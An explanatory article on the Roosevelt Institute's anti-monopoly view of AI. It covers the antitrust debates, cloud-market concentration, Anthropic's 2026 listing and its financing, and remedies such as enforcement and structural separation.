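# The Roosevelt Institute's anti-monopoly approach to AI and Big Tech

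## What is the Roosevelt Institute, and what does it mean by corporate power?

The Roosevelt Institute is a progressive American think tank based in New York City. It works mainly on economic policy and treats artificial intelligence first as a question of economic power, asking which companies own the chips, data centers and models, and what terms they can set for everyone else. Writers for the institute developed most of this approach between 2016 and 2018, before the AI boom, in reports about airlines, drug companies, online retail and search engines.

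The institute was formed in 1987 when the Eleanor Roosevelt Institute merged with the Franklin D. Roosevelt Four Freedoms Foundation. It is still the nonprofit partner of Franklin Roosevelt's presidential library. It turned to policy research in 2009, when it launched the Four Freedoms Center, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz is now its chief economist. It is mid-sized by Washington standards, with 75 staff in 2023 and revenue of $22.8 million and expenses of $14.1 million in 2024. Its antitrust work is part of a program called Corporate Power.

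Elizabeth Wilkins has been president of the Roosevelt Institute since February 2025. The institute's email announcing her appointment, *New Leadership at Roosevelt* (2024), introduced her as a former top adviser to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. Wilkins had been chief of staff and head of the policy office at the FTC, which shares the enforcement of federal antitrust law with the Department of Justice.

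"Corporate power" here means the ability of large companies to set terms for workers, customers, rivals and governments, including but not limited to raising prices. The institute's early reports more often use the economists' phrase "market power", but they also apply it to more than prices. Steinbaum, Bernstein and Sturm (2018), in *Powerless*, define it as a company's power to tilt a market in its own favor without producing anything of value or benefiting the public. By this definition, a company that shuts out competitors and lets its service decline has done harm even if its quoted price stays the same. This is harder to measure than high prices. An economist can estimate how far a price exceeds the cost of production, but whether a company has benefited the public is a judgment, and people who agree on all the numbers may disagree about it. The Roosevelt Institute's *New Rules for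 the 21st Century* (2019) put "corporate power" in its subtitle, next to "public power".

### The consumer welfare standard and the case against it

American antitrust law rests on two statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids monopolization and agreements that restrain trade, and the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that substantially lessen competition. Both are brief, and courts have had to decide what purpose competition should serve. Since the late 1970s they have used the consumer welfare standard, which judges conduct mainly by its effect on prices, output and quality for consumers. Its best-known advocate was Robert Bork, whose book *The Antitrust Paradox* appeared in 1978. Bork belonged to the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who held that big companies were usually big because they were efficient, and that competition from new entrants would restrain any that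 abused their position. On this view, breaking up or restricting large firms will often make consumers poorer.

Congress never enacted the consumer welfare standard. Steinbaum and Stucke (2018), in *The Effective Competition Standard*, note that the Supreme Court had not used the phrase "consumer welfare" in an antitrust case before 1975. They would prefer that Congress act, but conclude that courts and agencies could drop the standard without a new law.

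The neo-Brandeisian movement wants it dropped. The movement is named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who argued that antitrust law should disperse private power as well as keep prices low. Lawyers and activists have revived his view since the 2010s. Their economic objection is that a dominant company can hold down wages, squeeze suppliers or keep a new rival from starting without raising the prices shoppers pay. Their political objection is that rich companies can buy influence over the government that is supposed to restrain them. Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in 1938 that democracy is unsafe once private power grows stronger than the state, and both 2018 reports quote him. Outside the institute, Teachout (2026) traces the tradition back to the Boston Tea Party in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles*, describing it as a revolt against a law that favored the British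 East India Company over American tea merchants.

The two views disagree about below-cost pricing. Suppose a dominant retailer sells diapers at a loss until a smaller specialist gives up. Under *Brooke Group*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the specialist must prove in court both that the retailer sold below cost and that it was likely to recover its losses later through higher prices. This makes sense if the concern is harm to consumers, since without the later increase shoppers have simply had cheap diapers. A neo-Brandeisian would consider the loss of the rival harmful whatever happened to prices afterward. Steinbaum and colleagues say that Amazon did treat Diapers.com this way and that the test left prosecutors unable to challenge it. Their source is research by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group, not a court's finding.

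### Three reports before AI

*Untamed* (Abernathy, Konczal and Milani, 2016) was the first of the institute's reports to set out a competition agenda at length. It was a collection of proposals on taxes, trade, finance and monopoly, with a notice that the views were the contributors' own and not the institute's. The law professor K. Sabeel Rahman wrote the competition chapter with Khan, who was then at Yale Law School and would lead the FTC five years later.

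Rahman and Khan began with the merger guidelines, in which the two federal agencies explain how they review mergers. Under the 1968 guidelines, the agencies looked mainly at market structure, meaning the number and size of firms, but the Reagan administration's 1982 version had them look at short-term effects on price and output. Rahman and Khan reasoned that since the executive branch had made that change without Congress, another administration could reverse it the same way. They also wanted a statute with a "public interest" standard, under which agencies would weigh product quality, openness to new firms, innovation, the treatment of workers and suppliers, and the stability of supply chains. The statute might presume that a merger of competitors was illegal if it produced a firm with more than 20 percent of a market, unless the companies could justify it.

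The chapter's discussion of what it calls platform power comes closest to later arguments about AI. Amazon, Google and Uber run systems that other businesses depend on. Their prices are often low, so judging them by price reveals little wrong. But a platform's operator decides who gets seen, and it learns from the data which of its customers' products are worth copying. Rahman and Khan drew on railroad and telephone law to propose a nondiscrimination rule. It would require a platform to serve all customers, including rivals, on equal terms, much as regulators made AT&T connect competing phone networks to its own.

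Two years later Steinbaum and colleagues tried to show that market power had grown across the whole economy. They cited the economists Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout, who found that the average markup of publicly traded firms over their costs rose from 18 percent in 1980 to 67 percent. Another study found that more than three quarters of US industries became more concentrated between 1997 and 2012. A third, by John Kwoka, pooled studies of 46 mergers and found that prices rose by 7.29 percent on average afterward.

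This evidence proves less than the report's tone suggests. The report acknowledges that concentration is not the same as market power, that De Loecker and Eeckhout offer no causal analysis, and that Kwoka's sample is too small to settle the matter. Some of the concentration data are also very coarse. The 50 largest retailers took 36.9 percent of American retail revenue in 2012, up 11.2 points in 15 years, but 50 firms sharing just over a third of sales is far from a monopoly. The national figure also doesn't show a shopper's real choices, which depend on the town and the product.

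David Autor and colleagues proposed a rival explanation: "superstar" firms have grown because they are better or cheaper, which would produce concentration without abuse. Steinbaum and Stucke answer that this theory predicts falling markups at the largest firms and faster productivity growth overall, whereas the studies they rely on find rising markups and weak productivity. This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the markup estimates. They also acknowledge that economists such as Carl Shapiro question how much concentration has risen in properly defined markets.

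Steinbaum and colleagues proposed more far-reaching remedies than the 2016 chapter did. They called for breaking up some existing monopolies and suggested that regulators might forbid platform companies to compete on their own platforms, a form of structural separation. Where competition fails for other reasons, they proposed a public option, meaning a government-run service offered alongside private ones, such as city-owned broadband or public banking.

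In the third report, Steinbaum and Stucke proposed a legal test called the effective competition standard. Agencies and courts would aim to preserve competitive market structures that protect individuals, purchasers, consumers and producers; keep opportunities open for competitors; promote individual autonomy and well-being; and disperse private power. A plaintiff would have to show that competition had been substantially lessened, but not that consumers were worse off. Steinbaum and Stucke (2020) published the proposal again, under the same title, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*.

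Most of the standard's practical detail is in its presumptions. A seller with more than 30 percent of a market that is hard to enter, or a buyer with more than 20 percent, would count as having significant market power. If such a firm wanted to buy another company, it would have to prove that the deal would not materially lessen competition; today the burden of proof falls mostly on the government. It would be illegal for a dominant firm to keep its prices below marginal cost, even without proof that it could recover its losses. If a dominant firm controlled something essential to other businesses, it would sometimes have to sell it to them, for instance when refusing would exclude competition and block a new product that customers wanted, and the firm had no objective justification for refusing.

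Merger reviewers measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. One firm with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500, the threshold for a "highly concentrated" market in the guidelines then in force. Steinbaum and Stucke left their threshold open but thought that one no higher than 2,000 could be justified, along with a minimum of five significant competitors. The two figures are consistent, since five equal firms give an HHI of 2,000.

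### Is a test with several goals too vague?

The main objection to this approach is that a judge who must protect consumers, workers, suppliers, competitors and democracy at once has no way to choose when their interests conflict. A supermarket merger might lower prices for shoppers by forcing farmers to accept less. Companies could not predict the ruling, and inefficient firms would ask for protection from better ones in the name of preserving opportunities for competitors.

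Rahman and Khan replied that regulators balance competing aims all the time, and that lax enforcement also does harm, even if businesses complain only about uncertainty. Steinbaum and Stucke add that consumer welfare is also unclear as a concept. When an international network of competition authorities surveyed 57 of its members in 2011, 38 had no explicit definition of the term, and only seven agreed with the one the survey offered. They also reject the claim that the present standard is free of politics. *The Twilight of the Technocrats’ Monopoly on Antitrust?*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, likewise argues that a market economy depends on state action throughout, so some political choice about whom the rules favor is unavoidable.

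These replies show that the existing test is worse than its defenders admit, but not that the new one is any clearer. Steinbaum and Stucke acknowledge the difficulty. They write that no consensus exists on what an effective competitive process is, and that "without one, antitrust becomes a tautology." Their better answer is the presumptions, because a lawyer can explain a 30 percent threshold to a client. In the supermarket case, a chain above the threshold would have to show that the merger did not materially lessen competition, and the court would not weigh the farmers' loss against the shoppers' gain. That is predictable, but shoppers would sometimes pay more as a result. Where no presumption applies, the judge would still have four goals and no ranking of them.

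The worry about inefficient firms is easier to answer for the pricing rule than for the duty to supply rivals. The pricing rule applies only to dominant firms selling below marginal cost, or below average variable cost if marginal cost cannot be shown. A company with lower costs than its rivals could still undercut them, so long as it did not lose money on each additional sale. The duty to supply rivals has no similar cost test. Steinbaum and Stucke also exempt power that comes solely from skill, research, economies of scale or natural advantages. That exemption would be hard to apply, because most dominant companies owe their position partly to a good product and partly to something else, and a court would have to separate the two.

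The two camps may be closer on labor than the argument makes them appear. Some scholars have widened the accepted standard to cover "trading partner welfare", which counts harm to sellers as well as buyers, and others have applied ordinary merger analysis to employers' power over wages. A defender of consumer welfare can accept both ideas without agreeing that antitrust should disperse power for its own sake.

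### From antitrust to AI

AI enters the Roosevelt Institute's general program in *Restoring Economic Democracy*, published in April 2025, three months into Donald Trump's second term. In the foreword, Wilkins calls for institutions that are "more creative in curbing corporate power and strengthening workers' hand". The essays are by outside contributors, 23 by the institute's count, and the collection includes a note that no author should be assumed to endorse another's essay. "Economic democracy" refers to the idea, championed by Franklin Roosevelt, that political freedom and economic security depend on each other. In their introduction, the institute's staff list the growing influence of AI among the problems the essays address, along with the cost of living, housing and corporate power.

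The AI supply chain has four layers. The first is chips, the specialized processors that Nvidia and a few other companies design. The second is cloud computing companies, which install those chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. The largest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers and hold most of the cloud market. The third is developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which use that computing power to train models, the systems that produce text, code or images on request. The fourth is applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, which let people use the models for particular tasks. When one company owns or controls several layers, economists call it vertical integration. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine. It also rents computing power to Anthropic, whose models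 compete with Gemini, much as Amazon hosts merchants whose goods compete with its own.

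## Why does the institute treat AI as a problem of concentrated power?

Google is Anthropic's supplier, part owner and competitor. People in and around the Roosevelt Institute see this arrangement as typical of the AI industry. They trace it to a few companies' control of most cloud computing, which model developers need in enormous quantities. The cloud companies have also bought shares in the developers and sell models of their own, so money flows both ways and each side depends on the other. A cloud company can affect a rival's costs, funding and access to customers without raising any price the public sees, so the neo-Brandeisian critique of judging power by price applies easily to AI.

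Much of this argument comes from outside the institute. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, made the argument in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. The institute has addressed the subject mainly by asking outside experts about one company.

### Two forums on Anthropic's stock market listing

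Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The institute published a written forum before and after the public offering.

Wilkins introduced the first, the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026), on November 9. She wrote that the listing reflected the "immense power and massive share of the economy that AI megacompanies hold", and that the industry was becoming financially riskier. The participants were Ramzanali; Andrea Dehlendorf, co-leader of Democracy Takes Work; Molly Kinder, chief executive of the Breakwater Initiative and a former Brookings Institution fellow; and Brian McGrail, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. The institute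 first asked which single change would do most to make Anthropic accountable and share out its gains. It suggested changes to the company's structure, its duties as a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose), or who owns its shares.

Suzanne Kahn introduced the second forum, the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), on December 3. It included Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, and Brian Chen, policy director of the research organization Data & Society. The November forum had opened with questions about governance and who would share in Anthropic's success. In December, Kahn asked about the industry's circular financing and how a downturn would affect all Americans, including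 those who own no AI stocks.

None of the seven is listed as working for an AI developer or a cloud company. Arun and Scherer also hold AI residencies at the institute, part of a program that the Roosevelt Institute (2026) announced with Data & Society in October. The forums are therefore a better guide to the questions the institute thinks people should ask than to how the companies would answer them.

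The institute also connects the listing to labor. In its November 13 newsletter, *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026), it wrote that workers need a large-scale response to counterbalance the industry, and promoted a brief by its own Patrick Oakford proposing two labor reforms. This follows from its broad idea of corporate power. An employer can use AI to change the terms of a job however many companies sell AI models, so more competition among developers would not solve the problem.

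### Supplier, investor, reseller and rival

Training a model means running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterward takes more chips. Few developers can build all of this infrastructure themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported, based on documents Anthropic filed before its listing, that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), through April 2036.

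That is only part of Anthropic's computing commitments. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the October filing to put the total at roughly $800 billion. Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, an online tracker of deals between AI companies, gives $895 billion from the amended filing, with about half due before the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was $17.0 billion. At that pace, $895 billion equals about 13 years of revenue, so the company has to keep growing quickly to pay for what it has ordered.

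Amazon and Google are Anthropic's shareholders as well as its suppliers. Amazon was to own 14.7 percent of the company after the listing and Google 13.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds notes, a form of debt it can exchange for shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two companies' holdings at more than $300 billion at the offering price of $83 a share.

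The cloud providers also sell access to Anthropic's model, Claude, and many businesses buy it through the provider they already use. These cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, EconoTimes reported. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell competing models of their own, including Google's Gemini.

Amazon and Google have less control over Anthropic than these percentages might suggest. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, so Amazon and Google could not outvote the founders even if they acted together. A separate trust usually chooses a majority of the directors.

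Contracts are a more likely source of influence. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Setting terms for another company is what the institute means by corporate power, and Google needs no votes to do it. Ramzanali worries that cloud companies could "pick winners and losers" among AI applications to suit themselves, but this warning is not evidence that Amazon or Google has yet denied Anthropic the chips it needs or made Claude hard to find in its marketplace.

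By trying, each would also risk losing one of its largest customers, a product its other customers want, and shares worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic can also play its suppliers against one another. Technopolis News reported that seven chip and cloud suppliers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of the non-voting stock. Suppliers don't usually pay that much for non-voting shares in a company if they can dictate terms to it. A startup with ten employees and no famous model has none of this leverage, so the argument about dependence is more convincing for such companies than for Anthropic.

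### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer uses the money to rent that company's servers. The cloud company gets the $10 billion back as revenue. If running the servers costs $6 billion, it has in effect paid $6 billion for $10 billion of shares. It also reports higher sales, although no outside customer has bought anything.

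The economist Dean Baker sees this pattern at Anthropic. In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026), he argues that a substantial part of the money Anthropic spends on computing from Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, comes directly or indirectly from those two companies. They contributed indirectly because their backing made other investors more willing to fund Anthropic. Baker adds that investing in a promising company that is also a customer is not wrong in itself.

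Anthropic's accounts suggest that the direct part is smaller than Baker implies. Mowshowitz notes that by the October filing the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If it has spent only about $10 billion of its investors' money, its customers must have paid for most of its computing so far. But its future commitments of $895 billion are several times what it had in the bank, even after adding the proceeds of the listing.

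Nvidia has financed its customers on a larger scale. Francis puts its stakes in them at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier and more than its revenue for the quarter. Nvidia has also lent to customers and guaranteed their loans. After Jensen Huang's sudden departure as chief executive, Baker predicted that demand for Nvidia's chips would fall sharply under a successor less willing to do this. Anthropic's arrangements also include debt. Rijo reports that $42 billion of notes with the chip company Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent, at 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it comes due. Compounded annually, that interest would add more than half to the original debt over five years.

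Gryc (2026), in *Commodification of Intelligence*, does not find these deals alarming and compares them to the way commodity industries finance expensive infrastructure. A gas company, for instance, may need long-term commitments from buyers before it can borrow to build a terminal, and nobody takes those commitments as proof of a bubble. The comparison works as long as the final customers want the gas. In AI, that demand depends on whether businesses and consumers will pay enough for the models, and a deal between a chip company and a developer is not evidence that they will.

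Ramzanali points out that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies are focused on AI, and cites an estimate that AI infrastructure supported 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. Anyone whose pension tracks the stock market owns a stake in these companies, whether or not they chose to. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress act against circular equity financing and opaque debt.

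The fear of a crash is hard to reconcile with the fear of monopoly. A company with lasting power over its customers should be able to charge enough to pay its debts, but people who expect a crash think that AI developers won't be able to. Both fears can be right if the chip and cloud companies have power over the developers who rent from them. But the cloud companies have tied their fortunes to those developers, so a collapse among developers would hurt them too. Whether the fear of monopoly is justified therefore depends on how much power the cloud companies have.

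### How concentrated is cloud computing?

Ramzanali gives Amazon 29 percent of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. That makes 62 percent, which the essay rounds up to two-thirds. These three shares contribute 1,410 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index:

29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

The other 38 percent of the market adds little if many small firms share it. If none of them had more than 4 percent, they would add at most 148 points (nine firms at 4 percent and one at 2), for a total of 1,558.

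Levine (2025), in *How To Promote Greater Competition for Cloud Computing*, published a very similar estimate, putting the index at 1,542, or 1,570 including the smallest firms. A market split equally among six or seven companies would have about the same index. Under the federal merger guidelines in force when Levine wrote, in March 2025, a market was highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this measure the cloud market is only moderately concentrated. Levine, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, opposes new rules for the industry and calls it dynamic.

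The inputs to Levine's estimate are slightly inconsistent. The article gives Amazon 31 percent of the market and the three hyperscalers 65 percent of the American market. Those shares alone produce an index of at least 1,539, which leaves almost none of the estimate for the companies that hold the remaining 35 percent. The figures probably come from different surveys. Correcting the mismatch would not support the claim of high concentration, though, because with Microsoft at 20 percent, Google at 14 and no smaller firm above 4, the index would still be no more than about 1,700.

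The tests that Steinbaum and Stucke proposed for the institute in 2018 are less favorable to the hyperscalers. The cloud market would pass under an index threshold of 2,000, but it would fail their requirement of five significant competitors if only the big three count as significant. Amazon's share is 29 percent in Ramzanali's figures and 31 percent in Levine's, so whether it meets their 30 percent threshold for market power would depend on which survey the judge accepted.

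Even an accurate index would leave out much of what worries the institute's allies, because it measures shares of one market at a time. Anthropic doesn't rent out servers, so the index for cloud computing would not change if Amazon bought all of it. Google's chips, models and search engine don't affect its 13 percent share of the cloud market either.

The index also doesn't reflect how hard it is to leave a provider. A customer may start with seven providers to choose from but, in practice, have only one after building its software around that provider's tools. Ramzanali lists practices that raise the cost of moving, including discounts for customers who commit to spend a certain amount and "egress fees", which a provider charges for transferring data out of its cloud. Levine counters that Google dropped egress fees, that Amazon and Microsoft followed, and that more than 80 percent of businesses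 already use several clouds. But a company that keeps its payroll on one cloud and its AI work on another might still be unable to move either.

According to Levine, the Federal Trade Commission's report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies described discounts and contractual incentives that encouraged developers to use a single provider. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report, objecting that it speculated about future harm and implied that anticompetitive conduct was already happening.

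A better test would use a narrower market. A developer training a leading model needs a vast number of advanced chips in working data centers, not just cloud computing in general. Fewer companies can supply those, which would raise the index, although newer specialists such as CoreWeave, which focus almost entirely on this business, would lower it. The figure of 1,542 covers email archives and payroll systems along with AI training, so it is limited evidence for either side.

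### Is the market for models competitive?

The layer above the cloud looks much more competitive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models, and their leads are short. In *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, Wissner-Gross (2026) cites an outside estimate that Anthropic is about two months ahead of OpenAI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders by three to six months, and the best of them are Chinese.

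Buyers have benefited. Fortune (2026) carried an estimate that open-weight models are cutting the price of using AI by 30 to 50 percent a year. At that rate, something that cost a dollar would cost between 13 and 34 cents after three years. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described the market as unlikely to be winner-take-all and reported that some corporate customers were looking at cheaper models. The model layer does not look like a monopoly, whether judged by price or by the number of rivals.

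In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most advanced models tended toward natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. This is because training a model costs a lot, while serving one more user costs little. If training costs $1 billion and there are 100 million users, a single developer has to recover $10 from each user. If two developers each train their own model and split the users evenly, each has to recover $20 per user. A company with more users can therefore undercut a smaller rival until the rival gives up.

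So far that has not happened. One reason is that models quickly become outdated, so a developer that has spent $1 billion on training must soon spend again, which gives its rivals another chance. Running the models is also expensive, and that cost grows with the number of users, which weakens the advantage of size. Investors have also been willing to fund competing developers doing similar work, and some of the most willing were cloud companies. The circular deals that Baker criticizes have probably helped keep more developers in the market. Vipra and Korinek's argument still explains why there are so few, since hardly anyone can afford the fixed cost.

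Anti-monopoly advocates reply that these rivals can all depend on the same suppliers. Ramzanali notes that Microsoft is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, that all three hyperscalers have invested in Anthropic, and that Nvidia was becoming one of OpenAI's largest backers. Even fierce price competition among restaurants on one street does not lower the rent they all pay to the same landlord. The argument is sound, but it needs evidence that the suppliers charge too much. When Ramzanali wrote, OpenAI expected annualized revenue of $20 billion, less than Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud business took in over two months. Anthropic alone now brings in nearly $20 billion in a quarter.

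Open-weight models further weaken cloud providers' power over their customers, because a customer can run them on any provider's machines or on its own. Providers still keep some of that power, since someone has to own the chips. Google builds its own chips and runs its own cloud, while Anthropic rents computing capacity. If capacity became scarce, Google could serve Gemini first and leave Anthropic to look elsewhere.

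## How would antitrust, separation and utility rules work in AI?

The Roosevelt Institute has written little about how to stop a cloud company from serving its own model first. In *Designing the Next Wave of Competition Policy* (2025), Wilkins set three priorities: using industry regulators to curb corporate power, applying antitrust to labor markets, and opening policymaking to the public. She listed rules for AI markets as a subject for further study. The institute's list of antitrust publications from September 2024 to August 2026 includes a paper on AI agents in financial services, but no title on cloud computing or the structure of the AI market.

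Wilkins was more specific in a September 2025 essay for the Aspen Institute. According to Roosevelt Forward's *To Confront AI Monopolies, We Need Worker Power* (2025), she proposed requiring companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI to obtain federal charters, which would put workers on their boards and oblige the companies to consider how AI affects workers and communities. She also called for sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate for a whole industry at once. Both proposals would change who makes decisions about AI, but they would still allow one company to own both a cloud business and an AI model.

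A 2018 Roosevelt Institute press release, *New Report*, announced a paper by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman that argued for taking antitrust policymaking out of the courts. He later brought the same distrust of courts to AI. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that rules set in advance will work better than lawsuits brought after the harm.

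*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) has the most detailed design, including sample text for a bill. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published it, though Ramzanali advises the Roosevelt Institute's AI residency (Roosevelt Institute, *The Race to Regulate New Tech*, 2026). Max von Thun and Claire Lavin made similar recommendations for the Open Markets Institute in *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025). A December 2023 letter to the White House's National Economic Council, posted by Tech Oversight (2023), had already asked it to explore the main tools in these proposals: structural separation, nondiscrimination rules and public options for AI.

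### An invented cloud company

Suppose a company called Harbor has a quarter of the cloud market and owns 20 percent of Lark, an AI developer. Harbor rents servers to Lark for $4 billion a year, and running them costs Harbor $3 billion. Harbor also sells Pilot, a model that competes with Lark's. Pilot uses just as many servers, but Harbor supplies them at cost, so Pilot's servers cost $1 billion a year less than Lark's.

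Lark can't easily switch clouds because it would have to rewrite much of its software. If Harbor raises Lark's bill by $500 million, it collects the full amount as the cloud provider but loses $100 million as the owner of a fifth of Lark, for a net gain of $400 million. That doesn't count any customers who switch to Pilot because Lark has raised its own prices.

### Antitrust enforcement

Antitrust enforcement could begin at once, because the laws already exist. The Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, so owning only a fifth of Lark would not be a defense for Harbor. In the closest precedent, the chemical company du Pont owned 23 percent of General Motors and also sold it paint and fabrics. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the shareholding was illegal because it gave du Pont an advantage over other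 suppliers. The government had sued in 1949, but the final order to sell the shares did not come until 1961.

A similar order would make Harbor sell its shares in Lark. Harbor could no longer use them to keep Lark from taking its business to other cloud providers, and it would have less reason to favor Lark over the other developers who rent its servers. Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that unwinding such holdings would also make one company's financial failure less likely to bring down the others.

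But Lark might be worse off. Harbor would have no shares to lose value, so it would keep all $500 million from the price increase instead of $400 million. Pilot would still get its servers at cost.

The government would have to use the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization to challenge the overcharging itself. Courts usually look for a market share well above half, and Harbor has a quarter, so the government would need to persuade a judge that the relevant market is narrower, such as computing for training leading models. It would also have to show that Harbor had excluded competitors, because American law generally allows a monopolist to charge a high price.

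Recent antitrust cases give little reason to expect quick results. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but a year later he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He instead banned exclusive distribution deals, including deals for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He reasoned in part that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google appealed in January 2026. *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a second federal judge found that Google was also a monopolist in advertising technology but did not break it up either.

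The FTC lost its case against Meta in November 2025. It had sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg held that the agency had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of its past position. He found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

Each case took almost five years to reach that point. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the Google suit began. In *Too little, too late*, Baer and Wheeler argue that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. Baer once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division and Wheeler the Federal Communications Commission, so neither would be expected to oppose enforcement. According to SIEPR's *The next battleground in antitrust?*, speakers at a 2025 Stanford conference expected AI to make antitrust enforcement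 even harder.

A defender of the courts could argue from the same history that new competitors arrived during the litigation, much as the Chicago School would have predicted, and that a breakup ordered in 2021 might have addressed a problem that was already shrinking. This argument is more persuasive for Meta than for Google, which still had about 90 percent of the search market in Ramzanali's 2025 figures. It is even less persuasive for cloud computing, where a newcomer needs data centers as well as a popular app.

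Enforcement against AI partnerships has barely begun. The FTC's January 2025 staff report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, but did not allege that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson, who had dissented from part of the report, became FTC chairman within days. In *AI Antitrust*, Bologa (2026) reported on December 1 that American and European regulators were investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI supply chain.

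Merger review could become more important if the AI boom ends badly. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant companies could absorb their weakened competitors, as happened with the railroads. An exception in merger law would help them, because a court may allow a company to buy a competitor that is about to fail and has no other suitable buyer. If Lark went bankrupt, Harbor might be the only company that could afford to buy it.

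### Structural separation

Under Ramzanali's proposal, Congress would bar a company that rents out computing from owning AI models, AI applications or other software that depends on that computing. Harbor could keep its cloud or Pilot, but not both. The two resulting companies could not share staff or board members. An agency would decide which of the two businesses each of a cloud company's several hundred products belongs to, but companies would have to separate even if the agency had not yet acted. The rule would apply to cloud companies of every size.

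Congress has imposed separation rules before. In 1906, it barred railroads from hauling coal from their own mines, because a railroad that owned a mine could deny freight cars to competing mines. In 1933, the Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banks from securities firms, and *After the AI Crash* calls its version a "Glass-Steagall for AI". Ramzanali lists three more recent bills that would have separated parts of large technology platforms, but none became law. Wilkins's idea of federal charters might offer another route, since governments once wrote limits on a company's lines of business into its charter.

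Advocates disagree about how far separation should go. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several possibilities, including making Big Tech companies divest their clouds entirely and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers. A ban on owning a developer would clearly cover Pilot, but Harbor's fifth of Lark's shares may fall below whatever threshold Congress sets. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, one of Ramzanali's precedents, lets a bank's parent own up to 5 percent of the voting shares of almost any company. If Congress copied that rule, Amazon and Google might be able to keep most of their Anthropic shares, because most of those shares carry no votes.

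Separation would remove Harbor's reason to hurt Lark for Pilot's benefit. But Harbor would still charge Lark $4 billion for servers that cost $3 billion, and it would now charge Pilot's new owner the same. Pilot's costs would rise by $1 billion, and its users might pay some of that. Economists call this double marginalization, because two separate companies each add a profit margin where one integrated company would have added only one. A neo-Brandeisian might accept the risk of higher prices for some customers in exchange for fairer terms for Lark, while a judge applying the consumer welfare standard probably would not.

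Critics also worry that forced sales would reduce investment. A company that expects to profit from both servers and models has more reason to build data centers, and Google can pay for them with money from advertising. Ramzanali replies that a forced sale need not be a financial penalty, because shareholders exchange one asset for another and investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. A separate cloud company might also attract customers who now hesitate to buy from a competitor.

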